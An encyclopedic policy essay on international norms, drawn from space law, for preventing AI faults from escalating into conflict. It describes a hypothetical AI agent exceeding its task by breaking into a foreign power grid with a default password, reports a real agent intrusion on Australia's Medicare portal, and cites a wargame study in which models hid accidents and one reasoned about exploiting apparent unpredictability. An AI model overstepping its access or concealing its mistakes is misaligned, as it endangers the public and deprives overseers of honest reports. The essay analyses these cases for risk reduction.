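# International norms to reduce miscalculation from AI in military and critical-infrastructure settings

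## How an AI fault can be mistaken for an attack

Armed forces, utilities, hospitals and banks rely more and more on artificial intelligence (AI), and a fault in one country's system can do damage in another. International norms to reduce miscalculation from AI are rules between states meant to keep such a fault from growing into a conflict. Some of these rules already apply to other technologies, such as satellites and nuclear reactors, but for AI most are still proposals. Under these rules, states should take care around each other's critical systems, talk before risky activity and speak up quickly when something goes wrong. Critical systems are military command and warning systems, and the infrastructure whose failure would endanger the public (power, water, health care, finance and communications).

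Suppose a company in state A sets an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, to find and list outdated software on the internet. The agent finds a login page for the network that controls state B's power grid, gets in with a factory-set password and changes a setting. Substations across one province shut down. B's engineers can see that someone connected from addresses in A, worked through the network step by step and cut the power. Relations between the two countries are already bad, and B's cabinet has a few hours to decide whether this is an accident, a crime or the start of an attack, with evidence that fits all three. The case is imaginary, though in 2026 an OpenAI agent did intrude on Australia's Medicare portal.

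### Miscalculation and inadvertent escalation

Suppose the cabinet concludes that A's military caused the blackout, and orders its own hackers to cut the power to a city in A. The cabinet has then miscalculated, meaning that it has taken a harmful decision based on a false belief about what another state did or intends. *AI and International Security*, a taxonomy of risks by Puscas that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in 2023, uses the word in nearly the same sense, for decisions that follow from a wrong reading of an adversary or of the situation. A cabinet that dismisses a real attack as a software fault has also miscalculated, and any rule that makes accidents easier to excuse makes that mistake easier to make.

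Escalation means that a conflict widens or intensifies, which states sometimes want. Puscas distinguishes two kinds of unwanted escalation. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or from using a weapon incorrectly. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but provokes a response it did not intend, often by crossing a line that matters more to the other side than it realised. In the scenario, the blackout is an accident, but B retaliates deliberately, and its cabinet may regard the retaliation as a proportionate reply that closes the matter. Nobody in A's government has heard of the agent, so to them the retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack on a city. If A then mobilises, B has escalated the conflict inadvertently.

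### From a fault to a misreading

The simplest case is a malfunction. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), a policy brief from an American advocacy group, describes a hypothetical autonomous system that damages another state's nuclear launcher because of a mechanical failure or a faulty algorithm. At a time of high alert, the victim would see this as a limited escalation at best and the start of a pre-emptive attack at worst. The brief adds that physical damage may not be necessary, since a state could mistake a reconnaissance drone for an armed one.

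The AI fault can also be on the side interpreting an adversary's actions. Intelligence services have begun to explore using AI to sift satellite images and summarise reports, and Puscas warns that such tools can mislead commanders when stress makes people most inclined to trust a machine. Developers would have to train a nuclear early-warning algorithm on simulations, because there is no real data on a nuclear surprise attack. The Arms Control Association points out that such an algorithm could learn warning signs that mean nothing in practice and misclassify a conventional strike as the prelude to a nuclear one.

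The classic misreading of this kind predates modern AI by decades. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to advise his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. A duty to report accidents would not have helped that night, because nothing had happened in the United States for Washington to report, but it might have helped if Moscow had asked Washington about the warning.

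An agent can also do harm while working exactly as built. Puscas wrote in 2023, when language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) mostly answered questions, and her account of misjudged automation centres on weapons and decision aids. She did note that an AI system might, without malfunctioning, act very differently from how a commander would have acted. Agents with internet access bring that problem to civilian companies. This case is harder for B than a malfunction, which tends to leave disorder, because an agent that oversteps its instructions leaves a record of purposeful steps, such as searching, finding a password and changing a setting, that looks like intent to an investigator.

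Speed makes this worse. B may run automated defences that strike back at the source of an intrusion before any minister knows about it. Puscas warned that efforts to de-escalate a conflict between systems this fast may come too late. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), a study of how smaller wars could contribute to larger ones, lists shorter decision times and the poor quality of the information leaders receive among five factors that recur across the dangers it examines.

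AI complicates attribution, both the factual question of who caused an incident and the legal question of whether a state is responsible for it. The addresses in A may belong to a company, to a criminal who rented its servers or to A's intelligence service. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, which is published for anyone to copy and alter, knowing the model's origin does little to identify who sent the agent. Many copies of one model failing in the same hour would also look like a campaign.

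Governments that disagree about remedies have named similar dangers. In papers for the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons in March 2023, which Puscas reproduces in part, Russia listed loss of control through technical failure or hacking, and Pakistan warned of miscalculation and escalating reprisals.

A sceptic can answer that such incidents have nearly always ended well. Puscas herself reports that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation have been relatively rare, because leaders under great tension have usually looked for a way out. Kempkey and colleagues instead credit successful, sometimes barely successful, management with keeping the Cold War's proxy wars from becoming direct wars between the great powers. That management depended on direct communication between the two sides, decision times of hours, patrons' loose control over their proxies, and nuclear red lines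 that both sides recognised. If they are right, the record is reassuring only to the extent that these conditions still hold, and AI strains several of them. They also accept that AI could help through better monitoring and crisis-management tools, and they estimate the direction of the risk but say little about its size. The 1983 alarm fits either reading, since it ended safely but that outcome depended on one man's doubt.

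### Kinds of norm

States have several tools for lowering the odds of such a mistake. They differ in what they ask and in how firmly they hold.

| Norm | What it asks of a state | In the blackout | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Refrain from an act altogether | A's military may not attack B's grid | Binding where a treaty or custom contains it, as with the UN Charter's ban on the use of force |
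| Due regard | Take other states' rights and interests into account when acting, and adjust conduct accordingly | A sees to it that agents stay out of foreign control networks | Binding in treaties on outer space and the sea; a proposal for AI |
| Consultation | Talk to states that an activity may affect before going ahead | A raises a large scan of foreign networks with B beforehand | Binding in the main space treaty; a proposal for AI |
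| Notification | Tell affected states of an incident or a planned activity | A calls B during the night | Binding for nuclear accidents under a 1986 convention; voluntary or proposed for AI |
| Due diligence | Take reasonable steps to stop its territory, or people under its jurisdiction, from harming other states | A makes the company shut the agent down | Binding in general international law; states dispute how far it reaches into cyberspace |
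| Confidence-building measure | Take a voluntary step that makes its conduct easier to read | A and B keep a hotline open | Voluntary |

The prohibition helps B's cabinet least, because A's government never chose to attack anybody. People easily confuse due regard with due diligence because both concern care. Due regard governs how a state carries out its own activities, and some treaties extend it to the activities of the state's companies. Due diligence requires a state to police what others do from its territory. The modern duty of due diligence goes back to the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The word "knowingly" matters for AI because A's government cannot stop an agent it does not know about, though it can require companies to monitor the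 agents they run.

Confidence-building measures overlap with the other categories, since a notice that no treaty requires also counts as a confidence-building measure. Puscas uses the term more broadly than the table does, to include verification and military constraints.

The United States and its allies have promoted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. The Arms Control Association considers it too weak and wants binding rules that require people to oversee autonomous weapons at all times and weapons to shut themselves off when they lose contact with their controllers. It also asks nuclear powers to keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, with a person carrying information from one to the other. These rules would reduce the number of accidents but do little to help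 a state interpret those that still happen, which is the purpose of notification and consultation.

### What a notice is worth

Suppose A calls B to say that a company's AI agent got loose and caused an intrusion. An attacker could say the same, so B must judge how far to believe it. For illustration, assume B initially sees a 20% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Assume also that A reports 80% of accidental intrusions and sends a false notice as cover for 30% of deliberate ones.

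Picture 1,000 such nights. On 800 of them the intrusion is an accident, and A gives notice on 640. On the other 200 it is deliberate, and A sends a false notice on 60. B therefore receives 700 notices, of which 60 are lies. Silence falls on 300 nights, and 140 of those conceal an attack. In the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(deliberate, given notice) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.70 ≈ 8.6%

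P(deliberate, given silence) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 47%

One call moves B from one chance in five to less than one in eleven, and a phone that does not ring moves it to nearly even odds. Averaged over all 1,000 nights B's estimate stays at 20%. The notice makes the world no safer by itself; it sorts the nights, so that B can keep its suspicion for those that deserve it. Everything depends on the gap between the honest and the dishonest rates:

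| Honest accidents that A reports | Attacks that A covers with a false notice | B's estimate after notice | B's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 8.6% | 47% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 1.5% | 54% |
| 95% | 30% | 7.3% | 78% |

If attackers send false notices as often as states with real faults send true ones, a notice gives B no information, and B's estimate of the chance of an attack stays at 20%. This is the strongest objection to a duty to notify that requires no evidence, because an attacker can easily make a phone call. A notice is harder to fake if B can check it, for example by examining the agent's logs or watching the agent shut down on B's own network. If only 5% of attackers then send false notices, B can be almost certain after a notice that the incident was a fault.

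The last row shows a drawback of a duty to notify. The more reliably honest states report faults, the more suspicious silence becomes, but an honest state may be silent because it does not know about the fault. The company in A may not notice for days what its agent did in B's grid, so a strict duty to notify could push B towards retaliation against a state that had nothing to hide. To reduce this risk, either operators must be able to detect quickly what their agents have done, or B must make a habit of asking before it draws conclusions.

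The calculation leaves out the criminal, whom A may know nothing about, and it depends on B having some idea of A's habits. Two states with no record of past notices would have to guess every figure in it.

### Language models in simulated crises

The 80% figure for honest reporting is generous if AI systems come to advise governments in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides declared an intention and, without seeing the other's move, chose one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

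Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that side learned of the accident, while its rival saw just the harsher action.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. The prompts invited the affected player to consider signalling that it had not meant the act, but no model ever did. In its private reasoning after one accident, GPT-5.2 instead wrote that it opened a "madman" window in which the rival might fear its unpredictability. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. One attributed a jump in escalation to the other side's "low reliability of immediate signaling", although chance had caused it. GPT-5.2 twice ended in all-out nuclear war because the accident rule raised the lower step it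 had chosen to that level.

In the calculation's terms, the honest reporting rate was zero, so the other side could learn nothing from silence. A careful opponent would have kept the possibility of an accident in mind. Payne compares the models' behavior to a well-known human bias, the tendency to explain other people's acts by their character and overlook their circumstances.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics and that newer versions would soon replace these models. No people played the same game for comparison. The rules also give territory to the side that acts more aggressively in a turn, which probably helps explain why at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games.

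A larger test with a different design produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models. It varied the state that the model was advising and, in the 76 escalation scenarios, compared versions with and without sentences that raised the pressure. Running every prompt five times produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. A single question with fixed options involves no rival who responds and no deadline, so neither study's rate can be taken as what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

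For B's cabinet, the most important finding is that the models were often inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser that recommends a nuclear threat and then, ten minutes later, diplomacy is itself a source of miscalculation, and a cabinet that asked only once would not discover the inconsistency. However, Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often. The answers also depended on which state was making the decision. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers for North Korea involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call that a bias, since some states do threaten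 nuclear use earlier than others.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Jensen and colleagues do not support handing such decisions to models. They are concerned about the assessments and options that reach the people in charge. The study did not test people for comparison, so it cannot show that officials would be steadier than the models. The models also had to choose from a list of actions that ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. The list did not include sending the other side a private message or asking for more information, the steps that a duty to consult would put first.

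## Due regard and consultation in the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty has given states a binding duty to consult each other since 1967. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States opened it for signature in January of that year, and it now has more than 110 parties. Article IX combines due regard with consultation, which makes it an obvious model for similar duties on AI. Nearly sixty years of practice also show what such duties achieve once they are in force.

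### Article IX, clause by clause

Article IX opens by requiring parties to conduct all their space activities "with due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties" (United Nations, 2002). This requirement covers military activities, and "interests" is broader than legal rights. UNIDIR's *Outer Space Security Lexicon* defines the principle more narrowly, as a duty to take other states' rights into account when exercising one's own. The drafters did not define "due regard", and Schrogl, a former chair of the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee, points out in *“Due Regard” in Outer Space* (2026) that no authoritative body has interpreted it since.

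The next clause requires parties to explore the Moon and other bodies without contaminating them, and forbids them to harm the Earth's environment by bringing back extraterrestrial matter. States do act on this clause, through the planetary-protection rules they impose on their own missions.

If a state has "reason to believe" that an activity planned by it or its nationals, including companies, "would cause potentially harmful interference" with other parties' peaceful activities in space, it must undertake "appropriate international consultations" before proceeding. The state judges for itself whether it has reason to believe this, so a government that never studies the side effects of a launch can claim ignorance. The duty protects only peaceful exploration and use, so states can dispute whether it covers interference with a rival's military satellites. A state that has consulted may proceed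 over the other side's objections.

The treaty's drafters did not specify what form consultations should take. Japan's delegation wanted states to report to the UN Secretary-General, but the Soviet delegation objected that a direct message would reach the affected party faster. Listner infers in *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* that the drafters left states to communicate among themselves.

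The last clause lets a party request consultation if it has reason to believe that another party's planned activity would cause potentially harmful interference. Listner takes "planned" to mean that the request must come before the activity starts, but UNIDIR's lexicon also allows a request while the activity is under way. The difference matters for activities that last for years, such as operating a satellite constellation. The article contains no express duty to answer a request, no deadline and no procedure for settling a disagreement.

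Both consultation clauses go back to an American military experiment. In Project West Ford, the US Air Force planned to create an artificial ionosphere by scattering 75 to 110 pounds of tiny copper wires, which reflect radio signals, into orbit. Astronomers feared the wires would interfere with their observations. After a first launch in October 1961, in which the payload failed to disperse properly, an international scientific committee demanded that the United States consult it before trying again, and the Soviet Union applied pressure at the UN. The United States agreed to consult and to give advance warning, and the astronomers had their say before the second launch in May 1963. That launch worked as planned, and eight weeks later the experiment was found to have done astronomy no harm.

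### Answering for companies

Under general international law, a state is not usually responsible for what a private company does unless it directs or controls the company, or adopts the conduct as its own. Article VI of the treaty is stricter. It makes parties internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and requires companies to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. In the early 1960s, Moscow wanted to reserve space for governments, while Washington wanted to allow private firms. The clause settled the dispute by letting companies take part if a government was responsible for them.

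This makes incidents easier to deal with. After a near miss, a state must still find out whose object came too close to its satellite, which it can usually do from tracking data and launch registers, but it does not have to prove that a ministry gave the order. B's cabinet had no such rule to rely on in the hypothetical blackout.

Supervision is the weak point because states share no definition of adequate authorisation and continuing supervision, as Sandler notes in *Governing Outer Space* (Harvard Belfer Center, 2025). A government could license thousands of satellites, check very little afterwards and still claim to have complied.

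Articles V and XI also contain duties to notify. Under Article V, parties must immediately inform the other parties or the UN Secretary-General of any phenomena they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. Under Article XI, they agree to report the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". This wording allows a military operator to report almost nothing.

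### How a tribunal read "due regard"

No court has applied Article IX, but the phrase "due regard" also appears in the law of the sea, where an arbitral tribunal has ruled on what it requires. In 2010 Britain declared a marine protected area around the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean and closed it to commercial fishing. Mauritius, which claims the islands, had fishing rights there and a 1965 British undertaking to return the islands once Britain no longer needed them for defence. It brought a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and on 18 March 2015 the tribunal unanimously found that Britain had breached the convention, the American Society of International Law reported.

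The tribunal declined to find a universal rule in the phrase "due regard". Britain did not have to avoid every impairment of Mauritius's rights, but it could not simply note those rights and do as it wished. How much regard it owed depended on the nature and importance of the rights, the extent of the expected harm, the importance of Britain's planned activities and the available alternatives. The tribunal said that in most cases this assessment requires at least some consultation with the state that holds the rights.

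Britain had talked to Mauritius, so the case depended on the quality of the talks. The tribunal compared them with Britain's dealings with the United States, which has a military base on the largest island. In those dealings, Britain had weighed the interests on both sides, suggested compromises and offered assurances. It had done little of this with Mauritius. On this reading, a government that informs a neighbour of a decision it has already taken has not shown due regard, even if it holds many meetings.

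The award binds only Britain and Mauritius, and it concerned firm undertakings to one state, whereas Article IX protects the less definite "interests" of more than a hundred states. Still, it shows that judges can apply "due regard" by examining a particular act and its alternatives.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 imposes a similar duty in aviation, requiring states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they issue regulations for their military and other state aircraft. Later aviation standards, which have no equivalent in space law, made this duty somewhat more concrete by requiring states to coordinate activities that could endanger civil aircraft, such as missile firings, with air traffic authorities in advance.

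### Four anti-satellite tests

A missile that hits a satellite leaves fragments that travel at several kilometres per second and can disable any spacecraft they hit. Testing a missile this way ought to count as potentially harmful interference if anything does, and Listner thinks consultation arguably should have come first. GRIP (2026), a Belgian peace research institute, reports that the international community condemns these tests but that space law neither prohibits nor regulates them. Space law has no specific ban, but GRIP's claim is too broad if Article IX applies. Four states have carried out such tests since 2007, each on its own satellite.

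| Test | Height of the satellite | Debris | Notice beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 11 January 2007 | About 865 km | More than 3,000 tracked pieces, many still in orbit | China claimed to have alerted the United States, Japan and others |
| United States, 20 February 2008 | About 250 km | Most fell within weeks | Public announcement six days earlier |
| India, 27 March 2019 | About 280 km | Most fell within months, some stayed up for over a year | Warnings to aircraft about a missile launch |
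| Russia, 15 November 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,500 tracked pieces | None to Washington, according to the United States |

China did not publicly confirm its test until 23 January, twelve days after conducting it. Listner notes that even if China had alerted other governments, as it claimed, it did not formally invoke the duty to consult. Japan asked Beijing to confirm the test, but Listner does not count this as a request for consultation because it came too late.

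The American case is the only one of the four in which the government publicly addressed Article IX before acting. Officials announced that they would shoot down a failed reconnaissance satellite because its tank of toxic fuel might survive re-entry. James Jeffrey, the deputy national security adviser, said that the plan did not meet the article's standard for requiring consultation, but that the government considered it important to keep other countries informed. The announcement, like an unverified notice in the blackout, could not settle the question of motive, and Russia's defence ministry still suspected a weapons test.

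Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced India's anti-satellite test on television after it had succeeded. India's foreign ministry stressed that the debris would come down quickly because of the low altitude, and that the treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction in orbit. That last point does not address due regard. Russia's test forced the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, to shelter in their capsules. Moscow insisted that the debris posed no danger.

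No government formally invoked Article IX over any of the four. According to Schrogl, no party has formally invoked due regard in almost sixty years, and none has ever used the right to request consultation.

Under the approach the Chagos tribunal took to the British case, China and Russia owed other states considerably more regard in their anti-satellite tests than the United States and India did, but all four were obliged at least to talk to other states beforehand. The American and Indian targets flew so low that most of the fragments soon burned up, so the expected harm was smaller. China hit a satellite in a busy orbit where debris stays for decades, and it could have chosen a lower target or flown the missile close by without hitting the satellite. Russia had the same choices and knew that a crewed station was orbiting somewhat lower, at about 420 km.

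### The Starlink complaint

China's complaint about a private American company came closer to using the treaty as a channel between rivals. In December 2021 the United Nations circulated the *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021 from the Permanent Mission of China*, a formal diplomatic note about two of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Between May and June 2021, one of them descended from about 555 km to about 382 km, close to the Chinese space station's orbit at about 390 km, and on 1 July the station moved out of its way. On 21 October the station had to avoid the second satellite, which was manoeuvring continuously, and the Chinese operators did not know what it would do next.

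SpaceNews reported that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell had confirmed both close approaches and both evasive manoeuvres from American tracking data, and that he said the October pass was apparently within three kilometres. The two governments therefore had little reason to dispute what had happened, and argued about whether it had been dangerous.

The United States replied in its *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022* (United Nations, 2022) that its Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision. It said the encounters therefore did not meet "the threshold of established emergency collision criteria", as quoted in The Space Review, and required no emergency notice. It added that it had been sending China spaceflight safety information, including emergency warnings, since November 2014 (Listner, *China, Article V, Starlink, and hybrid warfare*). A Chinese foreign ministry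 spokesman responded that the United States was in no position to set such thresholds unilaterally (Zhao, 2022, in *China Daily*). The ministry also said that Chinese officials had emailed the American side after the incidents and received no reply.

China cited Article V, on dangers to astronauts, and Article VI, on responsibility for private operators, rather than Article IX. Listner suspects that China avoided Article IX deliberately, to embarrass the United States without creating a precedent for the right to consultation that others could later use against China's own military programmes. The note does not prove this motive, and Article V was a natural choice because astronauts were involved. But Article V requires a state to give notice "immediately". China's note came five months after the first encounter and six weeks after the second, so it could serve as a protest but was too late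 to help anyone avoid a collision.

In October, the Chinese operators had no way to find out within hours where the satellite was going. Any contact point with someone on duty could have told them, with or without a treaty. Communication has since improved a little. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, who directs NASA's work on space sustainability, said that China's space agency had contacted NASA for the first time about a possible collision and had offered to move its own satellite while the American one stayed on its course.

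### Too vague to bind?

Sceptics can point out that the wording of Article IX supports almost any conclusion. Listner argues that the word "potentially" makes the duty to consult very easy to trigger. On a literal reading, states would have to consult about nearly everything, because nobody can be certain that a launch will not interfere with somebody. The American position in 2008 shows the opposite problem, since a government about to destroy a satellite in orbit could conclude that its action fell below the threshold for consultation. Listner suggests asking what a reasonably prudent state would do, but concedes that rivals will disagree about what is reasonable. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on encounters between their warships is more concrete and lists particular acts to avoid.

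Even with clearer wording, states would have an incentive to keep quiet. Consulting about a military activity reveals that it exists, and probably some of its details. Requesting consultation can reveal how the requesting state learned of the activity. Western intelligence services likely knew that China was planning the 2007 test, yet no government requested consultation, and Listner thinks that Washington may have wanted to protect its sources. A state that uses the clause also gives its rivals a precedent for inquiring into its own programmes. The duty is therefore weakest for secret military activities, which are the most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding.

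Listner asks whether decades of silence have created an unwritten exception for national security. This is hard to establish because, as Sandler explains, a rule of customary law needs consistent practice and a belief among states that the law requires it, and a silent state's beliefs are unknown. The American statement of 2008 also counts against an exception, since an exempt government would not have needed to explain why the article's standard was not met. Schrogl sees the silence as neglect of a duty that still binds states.

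### A base to build on?

Supporters of the treaty can claim that even a vague duty changes how states argue. Because of Article VI, China did not have to show that Washington controlled SpaceX, and the dispute soon narrowed to how likely a collision must be before an operator has to give warning, a threshold on which engineers could agree. Schrogl makes a similar case for due regard. He thinks a formal request for consultation would send a clear diplomatic signal and could work as a confidence-building measure, and he urges states to start using the clause.

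Pressure can also work without a binding rule. *Antisatellite weapons and international law*, a chapter on how a ban on antisatellite tests might emerge, observes that changes in what a community finds acceptable can strongly affect behaviour. After Russia's test, the United States promised not to conduct any more destructive tests with missiles launched from the ground, and Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and others made similar promises. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to join them, but China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained. Of the four states that have tested since 2007, only the United States has made this promise. The campaign did not depend on Article IX, since its advocates asked for a ban on one specific act.

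There is stronger evidence that these provisions support complaints after an incident than that they encourage restraint beforehand. This seriously limits their value for preventing miscalculation, because a government needs an explanation while it is deciding how to respond.

Sandler wants to fill in the missing detail through a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of a treaty's members, as climate and arms-control treaties have. The conference would adopt agreed interpretations without changing the treaty's text. The legal basis is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate conference may count as such agreements.

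The conference could start its work on due regard from the voluntary sustainability guidelines that the UN's space committee adopted in 2019. It could declare that a state shows due regard when it disposes of dead satellites and reports break-ups, and set limits on the debris that an activity may create. It could also define continuing supervision under Article VI, including supervision of autonomous spacecraft. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025) found no binding rules for such spacecraft that explicitly address AI. Finally, it could require near-real-time notice of significant manoeuvres under Article XI, which is roughly what China's operators needed in October 2021.

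Sandler admits that the conference would probably be slow because it would decide by consensus, so any member could block a decision, including the many parties without an active space programme. The 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen failed to adopt a binding text because a few states disagreed. Creating the conference would also be difficult. Sandler dismisses amendments to the treaty as politically unrealistic, yet the most straightforward route in the paper is an amendment. A majority of the parties would have to accept it, and it would bind only those that did, so a conference without China, Russia or the United States could not settle what the treaty means for them.

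Other routes avoid this problem. Sandler acknowledges that the parties could treat unanimous decisions of the existing UN space committee as agreed interpretations, if they made that intention clear. Schrogl proposes that states ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on due regard. The UN General Assembly can request one by a vote, so no single state could block it. The opinion would not be binding, but the court could say whether a government planning an anti-satellite test must consult other states first.

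## A due-regard and consultation duty for AI developers and operators

In *Lessons from history*, Verity Harding (2020), then a Cambridge fellow who also worked for the AI company DeepMind, proposed the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for cooperation on AI. She reasoned that governments could agree on AI if the superpowers had agreed on space in the middle of the Cold War. She saw the treaty's short, limited text as a strength because it gave states a common framework before anyone had walked on the Moon. She also thought the treaty was limited because its drafters had not foreseen private space companies. However, Article VI does make states responsible for companies, and this may be the part of the treaty most worth copying, since private firms build most advanced AI. Harding did not discuss due regard or consultation.

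The news site Quartz reported her argument and contrasted the treaty's firm wording, such as its ban on military bases on the Moon, with the vague AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Article IX is also vague, so an AI rule modeled on it would be too. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that fixed rules on AI would probably be wrong or soon out of date, and that governments would also need a body able to adjust them.

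A framework convention is a type of treaty made for such adjustment. As Villalobos and Maas describe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, states first agree on objectives, broad commitments and standing bodies such as a conference of the parties, then later fill in the details through further agreements called protocols. The broad commitments, however vague, bind the parties as soon as the convention enters into force.

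Villalobos and Maas see two main advantages in loose initial wording. It could hold together states that might otherwise split into one AI regime led by the United States and another led by China, and it would spare negotiators from writing detailed rules before anyone knows what AI systems will be able to do. But the detailed protocols can take many years to follow. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it, although the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer followed its parent convention by only four months. Some governments may also treat vague minimum duties as the most they ever have to do. Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid, with detailed obligations where states already agree and a list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates.

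A duty of due regard could be one of the broad commitments, and a protocol could define interference and set deadlines for consultation. Villalobos and Maas do not suggest this; the contents they list include bans on certain systems, safety standards, joint research and emergency response. They also warn that proposals for AI institutions often rest on light analogies and may copy a model that does not fit. Any transfer from space law carries that risk.

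### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Most proposals for an AI treaty would regulate how companies train models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's 2025 review, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals made since 2023 set a threshold of computing power above which developers must meet extra requirements, such as safety evaluations. The thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. Such rules would affect how powerful a model becomes, but only indirectly what happens when someone connects it to the internet. An agent built on a model below every threshold could still change a setting in a foreign power grid.

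Two proposals of September 2026 come closer to a duty of non-interference. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants the United States and China to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a ban on autonomous AI attacks against nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and health care. He also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Both proposals address what governments do with their own forces, and neither would cover a company whose agent enters a foreign network by accident.

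The Rome Declaration, the starting point for the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It too concerns systems that states run themselves.

International law does not bind AI companies directly, but some argue that it gives states duties that cover the companies' systems. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI and published in Just Security, says the duty of due diligence arguably already covers agents that others develop or deploy on a state's territory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) goes further and derives a duty to regulate AI from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that states should act against a grave risk before they have proof of it. The paper is about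 human extinction, so even if its argument is right, the duty may not extend to a blackout. After the Australian intrusion became public, an Indian Express editorial, *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley*, called for international standards on agent permissions and incident disclosure.

None of these works proposes that developers or operators take account of other states' critical systems and that governments consult each other before a risky AI activity. If such a text exists, it has had little influence on the debate, so the idea is best treated as an analogy. It could draw on principles about transboundary harm as well as on space law. Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration on the environment, as quoted in a United Nations outline of the field, asks states to notify potentially affected states of harmful activities in advance and consult them "at an early stage and in good faith".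 The preamble to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), which never became a treaty, says that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory is not unlimited.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is purely an illustration. It comes from no treaty, government or published proposal, and it adapts Article IX to AI.

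> Each party shall conduct its activities involving AI with due regard to the critical systems of other parties, and shall by law require developers and operators under its jurisdiction to do the same. A party that has reason to believe that such an activity could cause harmful interference with another party's critical systems shall consult that party before the activity begins. Harmful interference means entering, altering or disrupting a system without the permission of those responsible for it. A party is treated as having reason to believe anything that reasonable testing and supervision would have shown. A party may request consultation about a planned or ongoing activity, and shall receive an answer within three days.

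The clause protects critical systems, but states disagree about which systems are critical. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and Tsvetelina van Benthem suggests in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that such designations may affect what other states owe under international law. If each state drew up its own list, one could declare so much of its economy critical that almost any agent on the internet would require consultation. Publishing the systems' addresses would also give attackers a list of targets. The parties could instead agree on which sectors are critical, and each could run a contact point that tells other governments whether a particular network is off limits.

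Interference needs a definition because the Outer Space Treaty has none. According to *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024), a cyberattack on a satellite would seem to qualify even if it causes no physical damage, but no legal proceeding has tested the term. The illustrative clause counts unauthorised entry as interference even if the agent changes nothing, since a government that finds an intruder in its grid cannot tell whether the next step is sabotage. Spying would also count, though looking at a public web page would not. Because no state will consult its target before spying, the clause will not restrain secret operations, but it can reduce accidents and help explain them.

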